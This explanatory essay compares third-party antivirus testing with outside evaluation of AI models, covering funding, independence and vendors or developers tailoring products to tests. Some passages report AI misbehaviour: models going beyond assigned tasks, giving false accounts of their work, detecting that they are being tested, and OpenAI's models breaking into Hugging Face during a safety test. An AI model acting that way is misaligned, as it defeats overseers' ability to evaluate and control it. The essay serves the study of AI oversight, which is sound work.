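# Security product testing as a precedent for third-party evaluation of AI models

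## How security products and AI models are tested by outsiders

For decades, third-party laboratories, which do not make security software themselves, have tested antivirus programs and similar products by running them against malicious software, or malware, and publishing how much of it each one stopped. Since about 2023, a smaller group of organisations has done something comparable with AI models. They examine a model, often before its release, for abilities that could help someone do great harm, for bad behaviour of its own, and for weaknesses in the developer's precautions.

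Security products are made and sold by vendors and tested by outside organisations called testers. In AI, the equivalent roles are developer and evaluator. Vendors and testers have argued for years over who pays, which version is tested, who may publish the result and what a good score means for users. Developers and evaluators are now negotiating most of the same points. Whether they can use the same answers depends on how similar the two kinds of testing are.

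### Why outsiders test at all

Buyers of an antivirus program cannot tell how good it is, and using it for a year hardly helps. If the program reports nothing, that may mean that nothing attacked the computer or that the program missed an attack. The vendor knows much more, because it built the product and can collect reports from the machines that run it, but it also wants to sell the product. Economists call this difference in knowledge asymmetric information. Buyers will not pay extra for quality they cannot judge, so vendors have little reason to supply it. Testing by someone other than the seller partly solves this problem, even though vendors often pay for the tests.

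Many of the people who lack information about AI models never bought one. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it. The victim of a cyberattack that a model helped carry out would have had no say in which model was used.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI evaluation body, the AI Security Institute, argues for outside evaluators mainly because developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and also decide which risks to look for, which matters just as much. Government evaluators also have knowledge about national security that companies lack. The institute thought the science was too young for an evaluation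 to certify that a system is safe. Antivirus labs do issue certificates, but only for a product's performance against a particular set of samples on a particular date.

### One antivirus test from start to finish

In March 2026 AV-Comparatives, a testing laboratory in Innsbruck, Austria, tested 20 consumer security products against 10,000 malware samples. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) describes how the lab chose the samples. The lab stopped collecting them at the start of February. It used data from computers in the field to pick recent and widespread malware, and it grouped variants so that no single family would dominate the set. It began with slightly more than 10,000 samples and cut the set to 10,000 by discarding the oldest of those that every product had caught, which showed no difference between products.

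The testers installed each product, with the latest updates and default settings, on an up-to-date Windows 11 machine. They scanned the samples offline and then online, because many products consult the vendor's servers. Then they ran the samples that the scans had missed. A product passes if, within a set time, it prevents or reverses every change the malware makes to the system. The later stages matter a good deal. Panda's product recognised 56.1% of the samples offline and 88.2% online, but had stopped 99.17% by the end.

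That last figure is the protection rate, the share of malicious samples that a product blocks. If a product asks the user what to do and the wrong answer would let the malware in, the sample counts as half blocked. No product received half credit in March. The rates ranged only from 99.09% to 99.98%, but the weakest product let through 91 samples and the strongest let through two.

A program that blocked everything would score 100% but be useless. The lab therefore also scans and runs harmless files and counts the false positives, the ones a product treats as malicious. It lowers a product's award if there are more than ten. A selection of the results shows how false positives affect awards.

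| Product | Protection rate | Samples missed | False positives | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 99.98% | 2 | 19 | ADVANCED |
| Kaspersky | 99.97% | 3 | 2 | ADVANCED+ |
| Microsoft | 99.93% | 7 | 3 | ADVANCED+ |
| Panda | 99.17% | 83 | 54 | TESTED |
| Trend Micro | 99.09% | 91 | 8 | TESTED |

F-Secure shared the best protection rate and still finished a level below Microsoft, because it raised too many false alarms.

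Vendors can then object, though the testing lab makes the final decision on what counts as malicious. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists some of the reasons vendors give for having blocked a harmless program: it was too new, hardly any of their customers use it, no customer has complained, or other vendors flag it too. The lab rejects many of these reasons, arguing that almost any clean program would count as malware at some point if vendors applied such rules consistently. Disputes about malware succeed more often. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes an older round with about 38,000 samples, in which nine of 21 vendors sent comments. They raised 38 disputes and the lab accepted 25, none of which changed an award.

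How well a vendor can dispute a test result depends on the evidence the tester shares. ESET, a Slovak vendor, complained that NSS Labs, a Texas tester that closed in 2020, sent it only the digital fingerprints of the files its product had supposedly misjudged and refused to share the files themselves. This is only ESET's account, and a tester has some reason to withhold its harmless files, since a vendor that has them can simply mark them as safe.

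Finally, the lab publishes the table and the awards, and vendors advertise them. Total Defense (2026) announced its ADVANCED+ award on its website. Its product uses an engine from Bitdefender, another vendor in the test. Ten of the 20 products use one of three engines, so the 20 results are not all independent.

A different test can also rank the same products differently. In AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, identical machines open the same malicious web address at the same moment. The lab's software records any changes to each system, so the result does not depend on the product's claim to have blocked something. In AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), seven of the same 20 products earned the top award. Six of the seven were among the ten that had earned it in the March test. The seventh, TotalAV, had its March award lowered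 one level because of false alarms.

### The other testers

AV-TEST, a German lab, dates from 2004, according to Trusted Reviews' *Understanding antivirus test results*. It awards products up to six points each for protection, effect on the computer's speed and usability, and gives its seal to those that score at least ten of the 18 points. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes one part of the protection test that uses only malware the lab found within the previous 24 hours. To test for false positives, the lab uses an archive of known harmless software and runs hundreds of thousands of cases.

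SE Labs, in London, tests products by imitating a hacker's attack step by step. Virus Bulletin, a British publication that began as a magazine in 1989, is best known for its VB100 certificate. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, replays the known methods of particular hacking groups and publishes what each product detected, without ranking the products. Many testers belong to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an association of testers and vendors. Members announce tests through it in advance, as MRG Effitas (2024) did with a plan that named the products it meant to test.

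### One evaluation of an AI model

AI evaluations have no such settled form. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* distinguishes tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, and how well a company's safety measures work. The same answer can mean different things in different tests. If a model refuses to write an attack program, a tester of safeguards records a success, but a tester of capability still has to get round the refusal, as someone else might, to learn whether the model can write the program.

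Suppose a developer gives the AI Security Institute pre-release access to a new model that may be good at hacking. Under the institute's early method, which it described before changing its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, staff start with a harm and work out how an attacker of a given skill might cause it and at which steps a model would help. They then build tests for those steps. In the simplest tests, the model answers questions and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by human experts. In a harder kind, the evaluators hide a piece of text, called the "flag", in a target computer and see whether the model can break in and find it. The model needs a harness for this, which is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions.

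Scores like these are hard to interpret on their own, so the AI Security Institute compares them with the scores of people or other leading models. A low score may also reflect a poor attempt by the evaluators, so they try better prompts, better tools and sometimes extra training. Evaluators call this search for the model's best performance elicitation. The institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might.

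If the automated results look worrying, people test the model. Experts probe it by hand, which is called red teaming. In an uplift study, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others use existing tools such as internet search, to measure how much the model adds. The institute called this scheme an ideal and estimated that the automated round would take one to two weeks, including the report, and the most thorough work several weeks. Actual tests can be much shorter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September 2026.

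Evaluators test the model's safeguards by leaving the developer's protections on and attacking them, for instance with disguised requests, to see whether a user could get help the model is supposed to refuse.

In tests of behaviour, evaluators set up a scenario and watch for things that nobody asked the model to do, such as going beyond its assigned task or giving a false account of what it did. These results are the hardest to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. He also said that it is very hard to learn much from such tests about other settings. Models increasingly detect that they are being tested, which makes conclusions about other settings even less reliable.

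The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three jobs for outside evaluators: checking the developer's own evaluation by repeating or reviewing it, examining the model by methods of their choosing, and providing expertise the developer lacks. An antivirus lab that tests 20 products side by side does only the second. The results of AI evaluations usually reach the public through the system card, the report a developer issues with a new model, though some evaluators also publish in full on their own websites.

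Besides the AI Security Institute, four evaluators come up often. METR, an American nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for models that deceive the people in charge of them. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for studying how models behave. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to the British institute, is part of the Department of Commerce.

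### Where the comparison strains

Anyone can buy a finished antivirus product, so a lab can test it without the vendor's help. Unreleased AI models run on their developers' computers, and the developers decide who may use them and how. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that taking part in an evaluation differs from having authority over it. They describe an independent evaluator as one that can use its own judgement and publish without undue influence, and that has the means to run tests, repeat them and continue its work over time. An evaluator that depends on a developer's terms of access may lack any of these.

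After release, the gap narrows because anyone with an account can query most models. But by then the developer has made the decision that the evaluation was supposed to inform, and some harm may occur before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier and that outsiders should test during training. Testing then would make outsiders more dependent on developers, even those with access much like an employee's, such as the embedded evaluators Anthropic announced in September 2026.

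Malware is also more plentiful than real examples of the gravest AI harms. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) used about 200 live cases, and the lab examines tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year to find enough that work. It can run each one on a spare machine and observe the result. Evaluators cannot do that with a biological weapon, so they use a stand-in, such as questions about laboratory work, and then have to show that it measures the right thing. A model that knows a lot about pathogens may be good at microbiology without being able to help someone make a weapon. Real test material can be expensive even when it exists. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw of the kind he needed for a hard hacking test costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian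 and North Korean governments.

Security vendors and AI developers also differ in the scores they want. A vendor always wants a high score. A developer may want a low one on a test of dangerous capability, because under the safety policies that leading developers have adopted, a model that crosses a set threshold triggers further precautions and risk assessments. The developer may also want a high score if the same skill helps sell the model. This difference affects which testing mistakes come to light. A vendor notices and disputes a score that an antivirus lab has wrongly lowered, but a developer has no reason to complain when an evaluator underestimates a model's dangerous capability, because the result is reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum itself suggests that outsiders repeat the tests when a developer reports a model just below a threshold.

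Tests of safeguards most closely resemble antivirus testing. In both, the developer wants a high score and outsiders can produce many attacks. Both also face the problem of false positives, since a safeguard that refused every question about biology would stop every misuse but would also refuse students with honest questions. Evaluators still have to estimate what successful attacks would lead to.

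## Who pays the tester

Most people who read an antivirus test pay nothing for it, though running one takes staff, machines and a steady supply of fresh malware. Vendors are the easiest to charge because they gain most from a good result, but they are also the people readers would least like to see paying. Security testers have tried several ways around this problem, and even the lab that warned most strongly against taking vendors' money sold them something. AI evaluators face the same choice with far fewer possible clients.

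### What vendors pay for

AV-Comparatives began charging vendors a participation fee in 2008, telling its readers that its costs had grown too high. The fee included the right to use any award a vendor won. AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure* states that the money pays for services, such as bug reports, lists of missed samples and use of the logo, and not for the test. Under the current policy, described in AV-Comparatives' *Funding*, vendors enter the public test series free of charge and can then pay for feedback and for a licence to advertise with the lab's logos.

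Melih Abdulhayoglu (2011), in *AV-Comparatives.org*, published emails that the lab had sent to his company, the vendor Comodo. In January 2010 the lab quoted €8,000 a year for its main test series. A test of a single product cost €2,000 if the lab published the result and €1,500 if Comodo kept it internal. The prices are old, and Abdulhayoglu published them while attacking the lab, but they give a rough idea of its income from vendors. Twenty vendors at €8,000 each would have brought in €160,000 a year.

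Virus Bulletin sells vendors an annual plan with a test every quarter. To earn its VB100 certificate, a product must detect at least 75% of the malicious files and wrongly flag no more than 0.05% of the clean ones. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors* describes a pricing model that "follows the value generated for your business" but lists no prices. The certificate lapses 60 days after the contract ends, so a vendor that stops paying loses it however good the product is.

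SE Labs funds its comparative tests by selling consultancy to vendors, and vendors pay it directly for reports on a single product. Vendors also paid for the fourth round of MITRE's tests, according to MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE offshoot that ran them at the time. Vendors get more than advertising in return. For example, AV-Comparatives tells them that Microsoft accepts its tests for membership of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a programme for security vendors.

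NSS Labs told buyers in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* to "follow the money" and to assume that a vendor had paid for any test that no product failed. It did not charge vendors for its group tests, and it bought products itself if it had to. Its income came from companies that subscribed to its research, but after publication it also sold vendors the right to use results in their marketing, which only vendors that had done well had much reason to buy. The British consumer organisation Which? also gets most of its funding from subscriptions and charges companies to use its endorsement logos, according to its *Our statement of editorial independence*.

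Subscriptions bring the tester's interests closer to the buyer's, but a tester that depends on them cannot publish all its results for free. Public funding avoids this problem. AV-Comparatives receives subsidies from the European Union, the Austrian state and the regional government of Tyrol, and calls them an important part of its income.

### How a fee could change a result

A tester can influence what readers see through its choice of products, without altering a score for money. In the 2010 emails, AV-Comparatives told Comodo that it tried to include only products that scored very well. It suggested a single-product test first, which "would not expose Comodo too much in case of low results". If a lab chooses products for its public table this way, the whole field looks good because the table leaves out the weak ones. To avoid this, NSS Labs tested some products against their vendors'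 wishes, arguing that a product good enough to sell was good enough to test.

Money could also affect how a lab tests. Comodo's product relied heavily on a sandbox, which confines unknown programs to limit the harm they can do, and Abdulhayoglu complained that the lab measured detection instead of protection. The lab replied that the sandbox did not work with its automated system and often restricted harmless programs too. Both positions are reasonable, and nothing in the emails suggests that payment decided the matter. But a tester that depends on a group of vendors has some reason to prefer methods that most of them accept. SE Labs' *Public and private testing* acknowledges that a tester might unintentionally favour a sponsor through its choice of method. This is one reason SE Labs does not publish comparisons paid for by only one of the vendors being compared.

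Payment most clearly affects which results are published. A vendor that orders a single-product report from SE Labs decides whether to publish it after seeing the result, so the reports on the website are more favorable than the average report SE Labs writes, as SE Labs openly says. In its comparative tests, vendors must commit to publication beforehand, since only one can come top. Virus Bulletin is stricter and never lets a private test become public or a public one private.

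In 2011 AV-Comparatives threatened to reveal that Comodo had "paid for not releasing their results". Comodo's Abdulhayoglu replied that publication would have cost an extra €500, which Comodo had not paid. By either account, the lab had tested the product and Comodo had kept the result from the public. Abdulhayoglu also quoted a contract that made even the existence of an order confidential. If such terms are common, outsiders cannot tell how many reports are unpublished.

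Finally, vendors can stop taking part. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that the number of participants in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025. MITRE made the 2024 round more complicated, and about two-thirds of the products detected less than half of what they were supposed to. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne did not take part the next year. MITRE's technology chief said that vendors who left often lacked staff or time, and he admitted that MITRE had gone too far in making the tests harder. Nobody in the article blames the fee. But when a hard test drives away paying participants, the tester loses income as well as coverage.

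None of this proves that a lab has ever raised a score for money. Peter Stelzhammer of AV-Comparatives pointed out that Comodo had paid and still got bad results, which he called "proof enough", but this shows only that payment does not guarantee a good score. Abdulhayoglu asked the lab to publish what each vendor paid. That would be a better test, because readers could check whether the biggest payers did better than their results elsewhere would predict.

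Comparative tests have one protection against favouritism, which is that a lab favouring one of 20 clients would hurt the other 19, who see the same table and have the expertise to object. The vendors' interests therefore conflict, except that all of them would like an easier test. An evaluator hired to examine one developer's model lacks this protection because the evaluation involves no other clients.

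### Who pays AI evaluators

Until recently, readers of AI evaluations could seldom find out who had paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much they disclosed, with two points for full information on an item and none for no information. The item on how the evaluators were chosen and paid had the lowest average, 0.15. Three reports, all developers' own, got one point for it, and the other 17, including every report by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, got none. A low score means only that a report left the information out, and some of these organisations described their funding elsewhere.

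METR is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. It does not take money from AI companies, and it now refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had written earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding.

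Donors have given METR much more since then. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from philanthropists. In August 2026, CNBC reported that METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but the increase is large. METR could afford to turn down payment from OpenAI when it helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

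Donations also create pressures. Donors choose which evaluators exist, and people who give because they fear a catastrophe will mostly fund tests for catastrophe. An evaluator that depends on them may examine everyday harms less closely, or may find it awkward to report that a feared danger is small. But donations avoid the pressure most critics worry about, which is a developer threatening to withdraw its money.

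METR does accept payment in kind. Developers give it access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by the amount of text processed. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives, since several developers provided it even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. A developer that took offence at a report could stop providing it. METR could buy tokens for released models, but access to unreleased models is not for sale.

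Other evaluators have investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Investors expect their money back, so such a firm needs paying customers. It resembles NSS Labs with its subscribers if those customers are companies choosing between models, but it has the problem NSS Labs warned about if they are the models' developers.

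Anthropic will pay directly for the work of its embedded evaluators, who are employees of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. They will work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and judge whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic defended paying them itself by saying the task was urgent. It acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. METR and other nonprofits were discussing piloting parts of the same idea with their own money.

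Losing one client endangers a large firm like Accenture less than a small nonprofit, but size has not always protected auditors from pressure from clients. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms of its time. It earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of the fraud that later brought Enron down. A consulting firm that evaluates AI developers could also hope for other business from them, and losing that business may hurt it more than losing the evaluation fee.

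Credit ratings are the usual warning about letting a company choose and pay its own assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they wanted to sell. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another that would give it. This gave agencies that wanted repeat business a reason to be generous. Investors relied on the grades, and securities built on risky mortgages carried the best ones until the housing market collapsed.

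Antivirus vendors can also shop around by advertising whichever lab's award suits them, but the other labs' tables remain public and buyers can compare them. AI developers are more like the banks that shopped for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They choose their evaluators one at a time, and outsiders can't see which evaluations they decided not to order. The situation is better than in 2008 in one respect, because few buyers or regulators yet rely on AI evaluations the way investors relied on credit ratings. As more of them do, a lenient evaluation becomes worth more to the developer.

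### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In one AI case, the tester was late to disclose a developer's support. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems written by mathematicians. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that developers could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. On the same day, a revised version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time.

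Some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved. After one contributor's complaint spread online in January 2025, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch had made a mistake and should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

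Epoch promised to tell contributors about funding and access to data at the start of future projects. It also prepared 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI, to check whether a model did worse on material its developer had not seen. Epoch also ran its own tests of models on the benchmark, and in April 2025 it measured the released version of o3 at about 10%. The model and test conditions differed from those behind the December score, so the gap between the two scores does not show that OpenAI cheated. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems.

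In return for its funding, OpenAI got early access to the questions, and its role as funder went undisclosed for several weeks. Both mattered to anyone who thought the December score was independent. If an antivirus lab sold one vendor its samples before a comparative test, its other 19 clients would object. OpenAI's competitors could not object because they did not know about the arrangement.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

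Most arguments about payment rest on scandals, which show that something went wrong but not how often, or whether different rules would have helped. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested one set of rules in a field experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

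The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned 233 of them to a different audit system. At these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting the plants choose them. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and technicians repeated a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended partly on how closely their figures matched the repeat measurements. The other plants carried on as before.

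Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had decided beforehand that the plants would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the change did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most.

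This is much stronger evidence than a scandal, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. The plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so nobody can say what central payment would have achieved alone. A reformer who adopted only central payment might leave out the more important changes.

The re-checks are also the hardest part to carry over to AI. A technician who measures the same chimney a few days later can show that the first figure was wrong. But an AI evaluator that wants to please a developer can make a half-hearted attempt to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model and truthfully report that it found little. Catching this requires someone else to search again with more effort, which can cost as much as the original evaluation. Antivirus testing is closer to the Gujarat case, since a second lab can check a result by running the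 same file on the same version of the product.

### A common fund for AI evaluation

Several proposals would have the developer pay for an evaluation but not choose the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, it recommends disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

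Koivula and Tlaie suggest a voluntary fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the evaluators and pay them, and evaluators could work with one company only for a set period. Even the largest contribution would be smaller than the commitments METR raised in six months of 2026, so sums of this size are feasible.

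Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay, because they think a voluntary fund would depend too much on goodwill. Their example is the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta set up a trust for the board with an initial $130 million over six years. The trust cannot simply hand the money back, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

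In one proposal, a single public or standalone body decides which evaluators qualify as independent verification organizations. A fund administrator, independent of both the companies and the evaluators, collects fees in advance on a sliding scale that accounts for how much work a company's models require. For each job, qualified evaluators submit a test plan, and the administrator checks their competence and security before comparing prices. If several are good enough, it rotates the work among them or holds an open competition. The developer can object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose the evaluator it prefers.

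The administrator pays the evaluator in stages, as it finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its report. The evaluator earns the same whatever it finds, with no bonus for finding more faults, since a bonus would bias it toward reporting them. Part of the fund goes into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, the plan's closest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto the use of this reserve.

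The plan's precedents show that a regulator can collect the money, but the Gujarat experiment is better evidence than any of them that taking away a company's choice of tester produces more honest reports. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies, collects mandatory fees from those companies. But the fees pay for the supervision, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees toward the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they run the clinical trials under review themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer to the plan because it can appoint an outside expert to examine a firm and make the firm pay, although it sometimes lets the firm appoint the expert.

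Delay is a stronger objection to the plan than expense. The fees would be small for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars, but the plan needs an administrator, a committee to allocate the work, a body to settle disputes and regular audits of the fund. A round of bids could easily take longer than the few days that SecureBio had with Astra. The administrator could avoid this delay by assigning evaluators to a developer for a year at a time, but that would let the two sides get comfortable with each other.

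Expertise is a more serious difficulty. Gujarat could assign auditors by lot because any qualified auditor could take the readings. AI evaluators are few and specialised, and METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators assigned by competence, which the committee must be able to judge. Most people with that ability already work for developers or evaluators, and developers can pay them more. The plan would let both groups give technical advice but not vote. It would also spend part of the fund on training and on grants for new evaluators, which should help in time, though not with the next few models.

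Another risk is capture, in which an industry gains control over the people meant to check it. A pool frees evaluators from dependence on a single client, but they still depend on the industry, and in AI a few very large companies would supply most of the money. These companies compete with each other, but like the vendors in an antivirus test they would all prefer low fees and mild evaluations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom and helped draft a federal bill on independent verification, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the developers' favour. With government control, the risk is that whoever holds office decides which dangers count. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit both risks with fixed terms for committee members, published rules and a yearly public audit of the fund. All four work in AI evaluation,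 so they know the field well and would also benefit from a law that guarantees its budget.

Even a generous fund could not guarantee evaluators access to unreleased models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence depends partly on whether an auditor loses its business after an unfavourable report. An evaluator of unreleased models can lose work this way even if its funder stays the same, because the developer can give it less time or less access for the next model.

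## Products and models prepared for the test

A vendor can influence a test without influencing the tester, because it makes the product. It can submit a different version from the one its customers use, or the same version with other settings. It can adjust the product to material it expects in the test, or take the test several times and publish only the best result. People call all of these cheating, but each needs its own countermeasure. For example, a lab can avoid a specially submitted version by downloading the product from the vendor's website as a customer would, but this won't help if every copy treats the lab's files as a special case.

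Some preparation is honest and useful. Virus Bulletin emails each vendor at least ten days before a test to invite new builds and configuration instructions, according to the test plan for its 2026 series, published by AMTSO (2025), the association of testers and vendors. Without this help, a lab might set up a product wrongly, and the results would reflect its own mistake. But a vendor could also use the ten days to prepare a product that no customer will receive.

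### Qihoo 360's borrowed engine

Qihoo 360 was China's largest security vendor in 2015 and claimed 509 million monthly users for its PC products. Its antivirus program contained four engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. One was Qihoo's own, called QVM, and another came from Bitdefender, a Romanian vendor.

On 20 April 2015, an article on a platform run by Baidu, a Chinese competitor, accused Qihoo of cheating in AV-Comparatives' tests. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) cites sources who said the article had prompted AV-Comparatives to investigate. AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin joined the investigation, and on 30 April the three labs published their findings in *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*.

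Every product Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine switched on and QVM switched off. As far as the labs could determine, the versions available to users in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. The labs said all their test data indicated that those users would get considerably weaker protection and probably more false positives. Users could change the settings, but most people never do. Qihoo had also switched on detection of cracked software and directed the product's online queries to servers closer to the labs. Qihoo confirmed the difference in engines only after several requests. The labs revoked all certifications and rankings Qihoo's products had received that year.

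Qihoo 360 replied that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the products, and that the labs had confirmed it. It said it kept the outside engine off for the public because most of its users had less powerful computers, a limit that did not apply in a lab. It also claimed that nobody had said its users got less protection than the tests recorded.

The labs had said the same. Qihoo's claim that it declared everything is also hard to reconcile with the labs' account that they had to ask several times. Even a full declaration would have informed only the labs. Readers of the results would still have assumed that the score described the product on their own computers. The point about weak computers hurts Qihoo's case, because it means Qihoo knew that the tested configuration did not suit most of its users.

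It is less clear how much the engine mattered. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* lists the company's results over several years. In December 2014, a product labelled "QVM" received 5.5 out of 6 points for protection, the same as another Qihoo product in that round. In October 2017, the default engine received 1 point, while a configuration with engines from Avira and Bitdefender received 4. Only the later result supports the labs' view, but the two results come from different versions nearly three years apart.

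Qihoo also argued that the tests reflected the habits of Western internet users. According to Computerworld, the company complained that the labs flagged popular Chinese add-ons as malware even though the add-ons did nothing malicious. This may be a good reason for a different test, but it doesn't justify submitting a different configuration to the existing one. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported that the company would stop taking part in all three labs' tests. By August 2015, AV-TEST was again listing results for a Qihoo product.

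Obtaining products as customers do may not be enough to keep labs from testing a special version. AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* for November and December 2014 shows that the lab's rules already called for default settings and the latest public version. Computerworld reported that the labs got the software from Qihoo because it was not widely available outside China. The labs said that the special configuration had also appeared on "ostensibly public" parts of Qihoo's websites, so a lab that downloaded its own copy could still have got the wrong one. To be sure it had the version customers used, a lab would have to compare its copy with those on ordinary users' computers in the vendor's main markets.

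### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Something similar happened in AI ten years later. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. Its operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, turns the votes into ratings. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised a rating near the top of the leaderboard. The rating belonged to a different variant, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters.

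LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In these, the model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

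Meta's defence resembled Qihoo's. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the leaderboard's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its variant "Experimental". But readers could not tell from the label that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Meta had a somewhat better excuse than Qihoo, because AV-TEST already had a written rule about public versions in 2014, while LMArena tightened its policy only after the Llama 4 episode.

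Arena's rules of April 2026 close most of this gap. A developer that wants a score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. The model has to be publicly available within two weeks of the score, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Arena does the same if the released model differs from the one it tested.

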